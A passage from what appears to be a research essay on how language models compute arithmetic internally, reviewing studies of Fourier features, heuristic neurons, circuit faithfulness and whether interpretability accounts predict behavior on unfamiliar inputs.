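to the score of answer c, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and k now stands for the angle of one step around the circle. If there were infinitely many neurons, one for every phase, their contributions would add up to an integral with a simple value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

with φ running once around the circle. This is the wave that peaks at the right answer. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, as students do when they first learn integration. Each neuron is one rectangle. The neuron's trained weights set the rectangle's width, and its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase.

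With this account, Yip and colleagues could bound the layer's error in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running all 3,481 pairs. They found the same structure in another 150 transformers. The guarantee is modest. A bound counts as meaningful if the error is smaller than the quantity the layer is supposed to compute, which doesn't ensure that every answer is right.

This is the clearest case of heuristics that are parts of one algorithm. A single rectangle is a crude rule that favors a broad set of answers, many of them wrong. But a short recipe generates all the rectangles by spreading the phases evenly for each of a handful of frequencies and doubling them at the output. Even this recipe needed an addition, because the Pizza method is weak when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on a circle. The networks compensate with secondary frequencies, each twice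 one of the main ones.

Nobody is close to a comparable result for a language model. Far more of Llama is unexplained than explained, so a worst-case proof would guarantee nothing. Failure to find a compact proof would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have no unified algorithm, or it might have one that nobody has described well enough.

### Rules that don't fit the circles

The case for unification in Llama rests mostly on 28 neurons in one layer, while the heuristics study covers 200 neurons in each of 16 layers. It would be easy to run the labeling program on those 28 neurons and to check whether other neurons it labels as modulo or digit rules also follow waves. Many of them probably do, but several findings make it unlikely that all of them do.

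Range rules are the most intuitive example. The heuristics study used numbers up to 300, so its sums go up to 600. A circle with period 100 repeats six times over that span, so the model needs something else to get the hundreds right. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, and a wave with a long enough period looks like a range. Alternatively, range rules may supply the rough size of the sum, which was needed in addition to the remainders to solve 18 + 4. They would then belong to the same algorithm without being Fourier features.

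Digit templates are harder to fit into a single algorithm. A wave with period 100 can approximate a tens digit, but a neuron that responds only to numbers with a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place needs at least two waves of very different lengths, combined so that neither activates the neuron alone. Some modulo rules don't fit either. For example, the subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8 has no matching wave, because 8 is not among the six periods. One could add circles for 7, 8 and 13, but each would make the description longer and the unification less impressive.

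In Llama3-8B, the labeling program could not label about 288 neurons for each operator. The researchers had selected these neurons for their effect on the answer. Anyone writing a compact proof would have to treat them as noise and assume their worst possible effect on the answer.

Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operator are specific to that operator. This counts against a single algorithm for all of arithmetic, but not against separate algorithms for addition and multiplication. On a circle, subtraction is rotation in the opposite direction from addition, so if the model computes with circles, addition and subtraction should share many neurons, and multiplication should share fewer with either. The overlap between addition and subtraction would therefore be a better test than an average over all four operators.

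## Whether the mechanism stays the same when the problem changes

Knowing a model's mechanism helps predict its behavior only as long as the mechanism stays the same. Researchers can test this by changing the problem and checking whether the same parts still perform the same function. Llama also uses its addition neurons to answer questions about months and weekdays, and Pythia's heuristics changed little over training, but neither result shows whether a mechanism stays the same when the wording is new or the numbers are longer.

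### The same sum as symbols, words and code

In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The format greatly affected accuracy. On multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama-3-8B got 75 percent right when they were written as symbols, 97 percent as code and 65 percent as word problems.

For each operator and format, the researchers took 100 problems that the model solved and ranked the neurons from layer 16 onward by their effect on the answer. They kept the top 200 in each layer and looked for neurons that appeared in all three formats' lists. For addition in Llama-3-8B they found 784, which would be about a quarter of the 3,200 neurons on each list. The overlap was proportionally largest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the formats tend to share the neurons that matter most.

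In the *keep-only* test, the researchers replaced every neuron outside the shared set with its average, but left the attention heads and earlier layers unchanged. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division required more neurons. In the *knockout* test, they replaced only the shared neurons. Faithfulness dropped quickly, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. The late layers therefore depend on the shared neurons in all three formats.

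It is less clear that each neuron does the same job in all three formats. On average, only 31 percent of the labeled neurons in Llama-3-8B got exactly the same set of rule types in all three. For addition it was 54 percent, far above the roughly 5 percent found when the researchers shuffled the labels. Still, when a neuron's label changes with the wording, it is harder to believe that the label describes what the neuron does. Some of the changes may come from neurons close to the labeling threshold.

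### Repairing a failed answer

A model may solve 47 + 25 in code but fail when the same sum is written in symbols. In such cases, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of wrong additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of wrong multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90 percent when the activity came from word problems, and a more variable share when it came from code. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing. They conclude that most failures occur because the shared circuit is active in a different way, not because the model uses a different circuit.

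The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters, but the copied neurons may simply carry the answer over. They come from layer 16 onward, and from layer 19 a linear probe could read the answer more than half the time. About four in five of the labels on the shared addition neurons describe the result rather than the numbers being added. Copying a neuron for sums from 65 to 80 and another for sums ending in 2 is close to copying "72". Even if the model failed because it never brought the 25 to the final token, the copied activity would still produce the right answer.

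A *mismatched* control, which copies activity from a solved problem with other numbers, such as 31 + 12, could settle this. The failed run should then produce 43 if the neurons carry an answer, or 72 if they only put the circuit into a working state. The study's design includes this control, but the paper's text gives no result for it. The transfer does establish that the rest of the network responds to these neurons in much the same way in both formats, but not why the model failed.

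### Why a bag of heuristics can ignore the wording

Even if a model used exactly the same mechanism however a problem was worded, that would not be evidence against a bag of heuristics. A rule for numbers ending in 7 and 5 depends only on the numbers, so once attention has brought 47 and 25 to the final token, the rule works the same way whether they came from a line of Python or a story about apples. The wording wouldn't affect a unified algorithm or a lookup table at that point either. Varying the wording can therefore only rule out a separate bag of heuristics for each format.

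De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change of format in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They replaced digits with number words, as in "forty-four plus twenty-two", in 13 models. Median accuracy fell from 87 percent with digits to 36 percent in English, 18 percent in Spanish and 7 percent in Italian. For each format, they picked the 1 percent of neurons that most influenced the model's answer. Their overlap scores imply that English shared about 25 percent of these neurons with digits, Spanish about 14 percent and Italian about 13 percent.

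Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58). When the neurons for digits had little influence on a problem in words, the model almost always got it wrong. A correct answer was more likely when they had a lot of influence, but still far from certain.

Naganna and colleagues chose their neurons using only problems that the models solved, which may be why they found such a consistent circuit. De Varda and colleagues also included failures. The results are compatible if models solve unusually worded problems by using their usual neurons, and often fail when they don't use them. One could describe such a failure as a different circuit or as the usual circuit not being used, and I doubt the choice matters much.

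### Longer numbers and different circuits

Changing the length of the numbers is a more telling test, because the rule of addition is the same for any length, while a bag of heuristics may need new rules. In a workshop study, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, they patched the attention heads one at a time to see which ones mattered. The patterns differed between three groups of sums: those with numbers of equal length, those in which one number has a single digit, and the rest. They call a change from one group to another an *algorithmic phase transition*.

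The term "transition" suggests more than the evidence supports. They define a transition as any case where the circuits for two kinds of sum differ by more than a chosen amount, so a gradual drift would count too. They also patched only attention heads because they assumed that MLP layers mainly retrieve facts, but Nikankin and colleagues found that MLP layers do most of the arithmetic. Matching digits are also farther apart in the text when numbers are longer, so different heads could be fetching the digits while the same neurons add them.

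In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) repeated the comparison with all of the model's roughly 79,000 connections, including those to and from MLP layers. For each combination of lengths, Sun ranked the connections by how much removing each one mattered, then compared the rankings. The number of mechanisms depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same circuit. If a rank correlation of 0.6 is enough, there are about five families of circuits. At 0.4 there is only one, and as the threshold approaches 1, every combination of lengths gets its own.

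Sun's behavioral result is easier to interpret. Gemma tends to add more accurately when the longer number comes first, and swapping the numbers can change its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A general method of addition should give the same answer in either order, so at least part of the process, perhaps the part that finds the digits, isn't general.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Falling accuracy on longer numbers doesn't by itself mean that the mechanism has changed. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking them to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better, and failed mainly when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result.

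Two kinds of mistake explain 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88 percent of Claude's and 63 percent of GPT-5's. In a *misalignment*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. In a *close carry* error, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10, as when it answers 11 + 19 with a number in the twenties. Wen and colleagues propose that a model rounds a noisy estimate of the carry. Close carry errors also fit this account, because a column that adds up to 9 or 10 puts the estimate close to 1.

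Bie and colleagues compared the close carry errors with a simple formula. If each close carry goes wrong independently with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries. If the chance p of an error at each one were 0.02, the model would get 0.98¹⁵, or 74 percent, of such sums right. So a mechanism that works in the same slightly unreliable way at every column would still fail more often on longer numbers. The formula often matched the errors well, especially for Gemma 3 27B.

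Misalignments have more to do with reading the numbers than with adding them. GPT-5, whose tokenizer splits numbers into chunks of three digits, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

A mechanism can also stay the same but fail more often as the problem gets larger. According to *The Lookahead Limitation*, models predict a carry by looking only one column to the right. With two numbers, that column settles the carry unless it adds up to 9, which happens 10 percent of the time with random digits. With four numbers, the columns farther right can add as much as 3, so the carry is uncertain whenever the column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30 percent of the time. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the tens add up to 9 and seem to produce no carry, but the units add up to 18 and carry 1 into the tens, so the answer is 808 rather than a number in the seven hundreds.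 The paper reports that accuracy falls as more numbers are added.

### Just beyond the training range

Some failures are too abrupt for a constant error rate per digit to explain. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained several models on addition up to a fixed length. Lucie-7B, which they trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6 percent of sums right within that range. Its accuracy fell to 13.6 percent with one or two more digits and to 2.3 percent with three or four more.

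*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes such collapses to the way transformers encode the positions of tokens, which works poorly at distances the models didn't see in training. An experiment by Barman and colleagues partly supports this. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, extra information about which column each digit belongs to, but none about carrying. On numbers three or four digits longer than in training, accuracy rose from zero to 34 percent. So part of the problem is lining up the digits. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the difficulty of representing a longer number from the difficulty of adding it.

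They connect the collapse to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. His operation "quus" gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added smaller numbers can't show from those sums alone that they were adding rather than "quadding". Similarly, a model's correct answers up to 30 digits don't determine what it will do at 31. This is a good reason to look inside the model, where a switch at 31 digits might be visible, although an internal account based only on shorter numbers could miss it too.

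### Learning to multiply

Multiplying long numbers is especially hard because a middle digit of the answer depends on many pairs of digits. Numbering the digits from the right, starting at 0, digit k of a × b comes from

tₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The digit is the last digit of tₖ, and the rest of tₖ is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408.

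Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. When trained on questions and answers alone, it got less than 1 percent of products right, and a 12-layer version did no better. The two-layer network learned to predict the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. This fits the view in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) that models learn the simplest shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit. One such shortcut gives the last digit of a product, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied.

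The same small network reached 100 percent accuracy when its training examples at first included written steps, which the researchers gradually removed until it produced the answer without them. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieved those needed for the next digit. Training the network to predict tₖ as a side task, without any written steps, gave 99 percent. The architecture could therefore carry out a procedure that ordinary training didn't produce, at least for numbers of this length.

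Small changes in format can matter just as much. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer got 89 percent of products right with spaces between the digits and 1 percent without them.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that integer multiplication is difficult to learn because of how the numbers are laid out and processed, not because of multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its neighbors. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no errors in a sample of products of 4,096-bit numbers. A transformer learned the single update perfectly on the same grid but failed when it had to repeat the update on larger grids.

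Wei's small network is close to an ideal invariant mechanism, but much of the invariance comes from its design. It applies one local rule everywhere and takes more steps when the numbers are longer. A transformer has the same number of layers for every input, so it can't take more steps within a single pass.

### Chaining steps in writing

Written-out reasoning removes that limit. Each token a model writes becomes an input to later passes, so the text serves as memory, and longer problems can have more steps. When a model adds 1,847 and 2,625 column by column, each step only adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. There are 200 such cases, few enough for a lookup table. If the model also copies the right digits, records each carry and moves on to the next column, the whole sequence implements the carrying algorithm, even if every pass relies on memorized answers or heuristics.

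Keeping the steps of an algorithm in order can be harder for a model than carrying out each step. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to multiply a number of four to six digits by a single digit in writing. They first trained it on the separate steps, such as multiplying two digits or picking a digit out of a number, until it got at least 99 percent of each kind right. It then solved 42.1 percent of whole problems, compared with 13.5 percent for a version that wasn't trained on the steps separately. If the steps failed independently at the measured rates, the model should have solved about 91 percent of five-digit problems, so most of the failures must arise when it puts the steps together.

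Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of five-digit sums right and 39 percent of 35-digit sums. An error rate of 2.7 percent per column would give 87 and 38 percent, so a constant mechanism could explain this decline. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 percent to zero, which a constant mechanism can't explain, because at a constant error rate per column it should still have got about 25 percent of the longest sums right.

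### What success at mathematics leaves open

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues suggested that improving language models' mathematical ability may require changes to training or architecture. Sun and colleagues speculated the same year that models' failure to learn general algorithms for addition might be a barrier to more complex reasoning.

Unreliable addition did not hold AI systems back much in mathematics. Bie and colleagues note that AI systems had won medals at international mathematics competitions and helped mathematicians solve open problems while models still failed at long sums. By late 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. The suggestion about training has held up better, since developers trained reasoning models specifically to work through intermediate steps. Bie and colleagues still think that reliable addition without tools will require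 new designs, data and training methods.

This success doesn't show how a model computes within a single pass. A long proof takes many thousands of passes, and along the way the model can check a step, try another approach or run a program. It can therefore reach a correct proof even if every pass uses a bag of heuristics that sometimes fail, though some passes could equally use compact algorithms.

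The written steps are also an unreliable record of the computation. When Qwen3-32B added five-digit numbers using the rule it was given, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of steps. The steps were wrong for the other 66, so the model must have reached those answers at least partly by some other method.

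## How far a faithful internal account can predict

If researchers knew exactly which parts of a model produce its answers to familiar sums, one would expect them to be able to say what it will do with unfamiliar ones. But there is a fairly simple argument that this can't work for a bag of heuristics:

1. A faithful account of a network names what actually produces its outputs.
2. Such an account supports predictions about a new input only if the same mechanism still operates on that input.
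3. In a bag of heuristics, nothing common to the rules fixes what happens outside the cases they were learned on.
4. So a faithful account of a bag of heuristics extrapolates no further than the behavior it describes.

If the argument is sound, looking inside such a network can explain the answers it has already given, but a record of those answers would predict new ones just as well.

A prediction in this sense must be made before anyone runs the network on the new input. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for such predictions because they could reveal failures that existing evaluations miss. These predictions are rare. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually test their accounts by predicting the effect of an intervention, not the response to a new input. For example, Feucht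 and colleagues moved the sum 14 into questions about months and predicted February.

They also found that Llama can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, although it answers many questions about months correctly. Someone who had seen only those answers could easily have guessed that it could. They call the failure surprising. It fits their account of base-10 addition, but nobody used the account to predict it beforehand.

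### Why a single procedure seems to help

The argument is strongest as a claim about evidence. If a network adds by carrying, every sum that researchers trace is evidence about the same procedure, so 50 traced sums can support a conclusion about thousands of others. If it uses 3,000 unrelated rules, tracing a neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180 gives evidence about only that neuron. Researchers would have to check each of the other rules on new inputs, so they would be observing the network again rather than predicting its behavior.

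A model's answer depends on the relative strengths of its rules, and training has adjusted those strengths only on familiar inputs. A combination of rules that never occurred in training could therefore favor almost any answer, even if each rule still works exactly as before.

### An adder built from rules is asked for 130 + 245

Imagine an adder that can represent every number up to 999 but has learned only sums of numbers up to 99. It has two kinds of rule, and each rule adds one point to every answer it favors:

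- 100 last-digit rules, such as "if the numbers end in 7 and 5, favor answers that end in 2".
- 400 size rules, such as "if the first number is from 45 to 49 and the second from 25 to 29, favor answers from 70 to 78".

Each size rule gives a point to nine consecutive answers, which all end in different digits, so only the correct answer gets two points. The adder is therefore right on all 10,000 familiar sums.

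Suppose the model is asked for 130 + 245. Someone who has only the 10,000 answers would probably fit the formula a + b to them and predict 375. Someone who has the list of rules would not get a definite answer from it, because the last-digit rule for 0 and 5 applies but no size rule does, so all the numbers below 1,000 that end in 5 would tie.

But the labels describe the size rules only for numbers in the training range. A neuron labeled "from 95 to 99" may respond to everything from 95 up, since training never penalized it for doing so. The adder would then treat both 130 and 245 as numbers in the high nineties, favor answers from 190 to 198, and answer 195. Or the size neurons may respond in waves that repeat every 100 numbers. Then 130 would have the same effect as 30 and 245 the same effect as 45, and the adder would answer 75.

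| Account of the adder | Prediction for 130 + 245 |
|---|---|
| Formula fitted to its 10,000 answers | 375 |
| Rules as labeled | some number that ends in 5 |
| Rules, with the top size neurons active from 95 up | 195 |
| Rules, with size neurons that repeat every 100 | 75 |
| Carrying, with as many columns as needed | 375 |
| Carrying, with two columns | 75 |

All of these accounts fit the familiar sums perfectly. The fitted formula gives the most natural prediction, but it is right only if the network has a general method of addition. A unified algorithm can also have a limited range, as in the last row. A network that had learned to carry across two columns would leave out the hundreds and give an answer 300 too low. The small networks trained on modular addition have the same kind of limit.

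The example shows a gap in the argument. Even if the rules have nothing in common that determines what happens on new inputs, the weights determine how every rule responds to any input the network can receive. If researchers read from the weights that the top size neurons are active from 95 up, they can predict 195 without running the adder.

They can also predict kinds of error. Given any two three-digit numbers, the adder will produce an answer in the 190s with the correct last digit, unless that digit is 9. If it is 9, no answer gets two points, because no answer from 190 to 198 ends in 9. These predictions cover 810,000 sums, and nothing in the adder's record of perfect answers suggests them.

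There are a few candidates for this kind of prediction in real models. Sasaki and colleagues can predict errors where the number and unit cues conflict, but they partly fitted these cues to the models' behavior, so the prediction doesn't come from the models' internals alone. The one-column lookahead for carries is perhaps a better example, since it correctly implies that models make more errors when they add more numbers.

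### Accounts that leave out the causes of errors

The first premise is true by definition if a faithful account has the same internal causes as the network. In practice, researchers usually call an account faithful because it scores well, and it can do so while leaving out most of what causes the network's errors.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues showed this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), using one of the most studied tasks in the field. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, must complete sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the park, John handed a ball to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Earlier researchers had found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task, with a faithfulness of 0.956 when averages replace the other heads' outputs.

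Zhang and colleagues compared circuits with the full model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. This circuit and three found by automated methods agreed with the model 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the time when it was right, but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model on all of its correct answers and none of its errors, so these circuits come closer to describing how to solve the task than how GPT-2 behaves.

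One reason the account reproduces few of the model's errors is that they are rare. The model made only 225 on a test set of 26,000 prompts, so they hardly affect an average score. But when the researchers gave errors half of the total weight in an automated search, the share of reproduced errors rose only from 9 to 37 percent, and agreement on correct answers fell from 99 to 91 percent. Another reason is that errors tend to be close decisions, which any approximation can easily change. When the researchers compared equally close decisions, the gap between errors and correct answers shrank on some other tasks but remained on the name task.

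Zhang and colleagues found many of the missing causes by adding 63 components to the 26-head circuit, each of them one attention head at one position in the sentence. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the model's errors, up from 14.2 percent, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

Predictions from a circuit may fail on a new kind of input, because such input can give more influence to the parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. The same doubt applies to the arithmetic circuits, since Nikankin and colleagues built theirs from prompts the model answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues did not test addition, because the model made only seven errors on the available test prompts.

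### Early tests of whether accounts carry over

Under the second premise, an account is useful on new inputs only if the mechanism it describes still operates on them. Two early studies tested how often that happens.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To interpret a network, researchers often simplify its internal vectors, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the vectors vary most. When Friedman and colleagues did this to one attention layer, keeping only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original stayed almost perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone who relied on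 the simplification would have underestimated how well the network generalizes.

Another simplification, which made the layer attend to a single token, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified version matched the original well except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the original got about 75 percent right and the simplified version did slightly better.

They then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions matched the originals less well in the new languages. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which require a precise procedure, than for spaces and keywords, where local cues are often enough. This seems to count against the argument, which implies that accounts of heuristics should carry over worst. But spaces and keywords may follow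 much the same patterns in all four languages, so perhaps the heuristics were not really tested on new inputs.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2's circuit for the name task in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The circuit's published algorithm has three steps: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining name. The algorithm should therefore fail on prompts such as "After Mary and John reached the park, Mary smiled. John handed a ball to", where both names occur twice. GPT-2 still prefers Mary on such prompts. Its average preference corresponds to a probability of about 89 percent if only the two names are considered.

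The circuit's preference for the right name was 1.3 times as strong as the full model's, and 2.6 times as strong when Mary occurred three times. This apparent advantage was an artifact of ablation. In the original prompts only John is repeated, so the circuit has no connections for signaling that Mary is repeated as well. With everything else ablated, it could suppress only John, which was the wrong answer.

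When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. They also noticed that the model did better when the right name came first. They traced this to a head that mostly attends to whichever name appears first, which looks like a heuristic inside what researchers had described as an algorithm.

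So the short description of what the parts do together did not carry over to the new prompts, although the parts themselves did. "The same mechanism" in the second premise could refer to the parts or to the description. The description here was short and unified, but it still stopped applying as soon as a second name was repeated.

### Newer tests with more tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found for one variant of a task was still faithful on other variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the name task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and remembering which object is in which box. The variants changed the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and the researchers found a circuit for each one.

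In tests of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits carried over in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The addition circuits carried over fairly well, both ways in three of five pairs and one way in the other two, but five pairs in a single model are limited evidence.

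They also found that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. The addition circuit was useless for questions about boxes, with a faithfulness of −0.17, but a single circuit derived from an even mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains a single mechanism whose range researchers could work out.

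Researchers can also mistake one mechanism for several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using groups of tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, as if the model processed them differently. But connections found with one group also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to come mostly from the search method, which has to choose among interchangeable connections.

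This is a reason to be cautious about *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which reports that circuits traced on single prompts of the name task cluster by prompt format. It's less of a problem for Rai and colleagues, who tested whether circuits still work on other variants, not just whether they look alike.

### Checking the mechanism on the new input

The second premise leaves out that knowing a mechanism has stopped operating can also be useful. *Counterfactual simulation*, the most successful method in the study by Huang and colleagues, depends on this. It checks whether the model still uses a mechanism on a new prompt that researchers have already found on familiar ones. If the model doesn't, the method predicts that the answer is wrong.

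In the name task, one internal variable represents whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. The method takes this variable from the run on the new prompt and patches it into runs on several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the mechanism is working, the answers to those prompts should change to match the patched value.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they changed the language of the names, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and the model's own confidence scored 0.767. When they changed the currency format in questions about whether a price lies within a range, simulation scored 0.856 and confidence scored 0.631. Simulation was the best method on eight of ten such changes. It had no clear advantage on multiple-choice questions from many school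 and university subjects, where researchers know little about the mechanism.

This is the best evidence that internal accounts help with unfamiliar inputs, but only for a limited kind of prediction. The method has to run the model on the new input first, so it judges an answer rather than forecasting one. It also can't predict which wrong answer the model will give. However, the method doesn't require a unified algorithm. Something similar should work for a bag of heuristics, and De Varda and colleagues' results for sums written in words hint at this.

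The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition announced in July 2026, involves much harder problems. Participants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model solves and predict whether it will also solve altered versions, such as the same geometry problem with different side lengths. As starting points for participants, the organizers tried two simple methods on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the model's internal state was right up to 58 percent of the time, and a classifier that used its confidence while reasoning was right up to 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neither method uses an account of how the model solves the problem.

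### A rule with no visible effect in training

The best support for the third premise comes from experiments by Li and colleagues, who trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Every training string was either properly nested, which made it true, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, which made it false. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting parentheses. The training data contained no strings like the last two in the table.

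| String | Nesting rule | Counting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | true |
| `(()))` | false | false | true |
| `())(` | false | true | true |
| `)(` | false | true | false |

All the networks got at least 99 percent of familiar strings right. On the new kind of string, many followed the nesting rule or the counting rule, but a small group followed a cruder rule, labeling a string true if it started with an opening parenthesis. These networks can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones.

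Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the network suppresses it only on familiar strings. They didn't locate the rule inside the network, but their results fit this explanation. Only one-layer networks trained without weight decay ended up with the rule, and weight decay tends to remove parts that a network no longer needs. Some other networks of this type seemed to use the rule temporarily during training.

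If this explanation is right, an account based on familiar inputs could be faithful and still omit the leftover rule, which determines the answers to new inputs, because deleting that rule would change nothing on the familiar ones. More generally, the effect of an ablation on familiar strings was a poor predictor of its effect on new ones. When the researchers forced all attention to be uniform, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, but the effect on new strings was often large. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24.

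But the same experiments count against the argument's conclusion. Behavior on the new strings was orderly, and each of the three rules, including the heuristic, can be described in one sentence. The researchers could also predict which rule a network would follow by examining its internals on familiar strings alone. Some attention heads tracked the places where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones, and networks with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule. A similar prediction worked for 79 networks that turned statements into questions.

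These predictions didn't depend on finding the cause. For one type of head, the attention pattern was a reliable sign of the nesting rule but didn't help carry it out. Removing the pattern made networks follow the rule more often, and a quarter of these heads switched to attending to the opposite kind of position on new strings.

The argument concerns only faithful accounts, so it doesn't rule out this kind of prediction. But the method needs many networks trained on the same task, including some that researchers have already tested on the new inputs, and nobody has hundreds of separately trained copies of Llama to compare.

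### No account, or no short account

The argument's conclusion can mean either the strong claim that no account of a bag of heuristics can predict anything beyond the behavior it describes, or the weak claim that no short account can.

The strong claim is false. A list of all the rules, with their full responses taken from the weights, is an account of the network, and it predicts that the invented adder will answer 195 to 130 + 245. For a single input, working out how thousands of rules respond is largely just a slow way of running the network. But unlike a record of past answers, the list lets researchers examine a rule once and use the result for many inputs, and search for inputs on which rules conflict or none applies.

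The weak claim is more plausible. If the rules respond to new inputs in unrelated ways, an account has to describe each response separately, so the account can't be short. But this requires more than the third premise is usually taken to mean. The rules must respond to unfamiliar inputs in unrelated ways, as well as looking separate on familiar ones. In the adder, the responses are related if all the top size neurons are active from 95 up, and one sentence is then enough to predict the answers to most sums of three-digit numbers. A defender of the argument could reply that such an adder is not a true bag of heuristics, but then researchers can't establish that a network is one by studying it only on familiar inputs.

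We don't know whether the rules in Llama are unrelated in this sense. Nikankin and colleagues labeled neurons using numbers up to 300, but the model has a single token for every number up to 1,000. As a fair test, researchers could work out from the weights how the labeled neurons respond to larger numbers, predict which sums the model will get wrong and how, and then run the model on those sums. The weak claim would be wrong for this model if a few general statements about the neurons predicted the errors, and right if the predictions required a separate description of almost every neuron.

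Even if the weak claim is correct, rough predictions would still be possible. A short account might establish that the last digit of the answer will be right, or that the model will probably fail, without giving the answer itself.

It's also doubtful that a unified algorithm makes the difference. One short recipe generates all 500 of the adder's rules, so the adder has a unified algorithm for familiar sums, but that doesn't determine its answer to 130 + 245. The answer depends on whether the adder's parts respond to larger numbers as they do to smaller ones, and the same is true of a network that carries. A single procedure is easier to test, because it gives researchers one hypothesis about all the new inputs, which a few well-chosen sums could refute. Unrelated rules would each need a separate test.

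## Whether a model's goals could be a collection of heuristics

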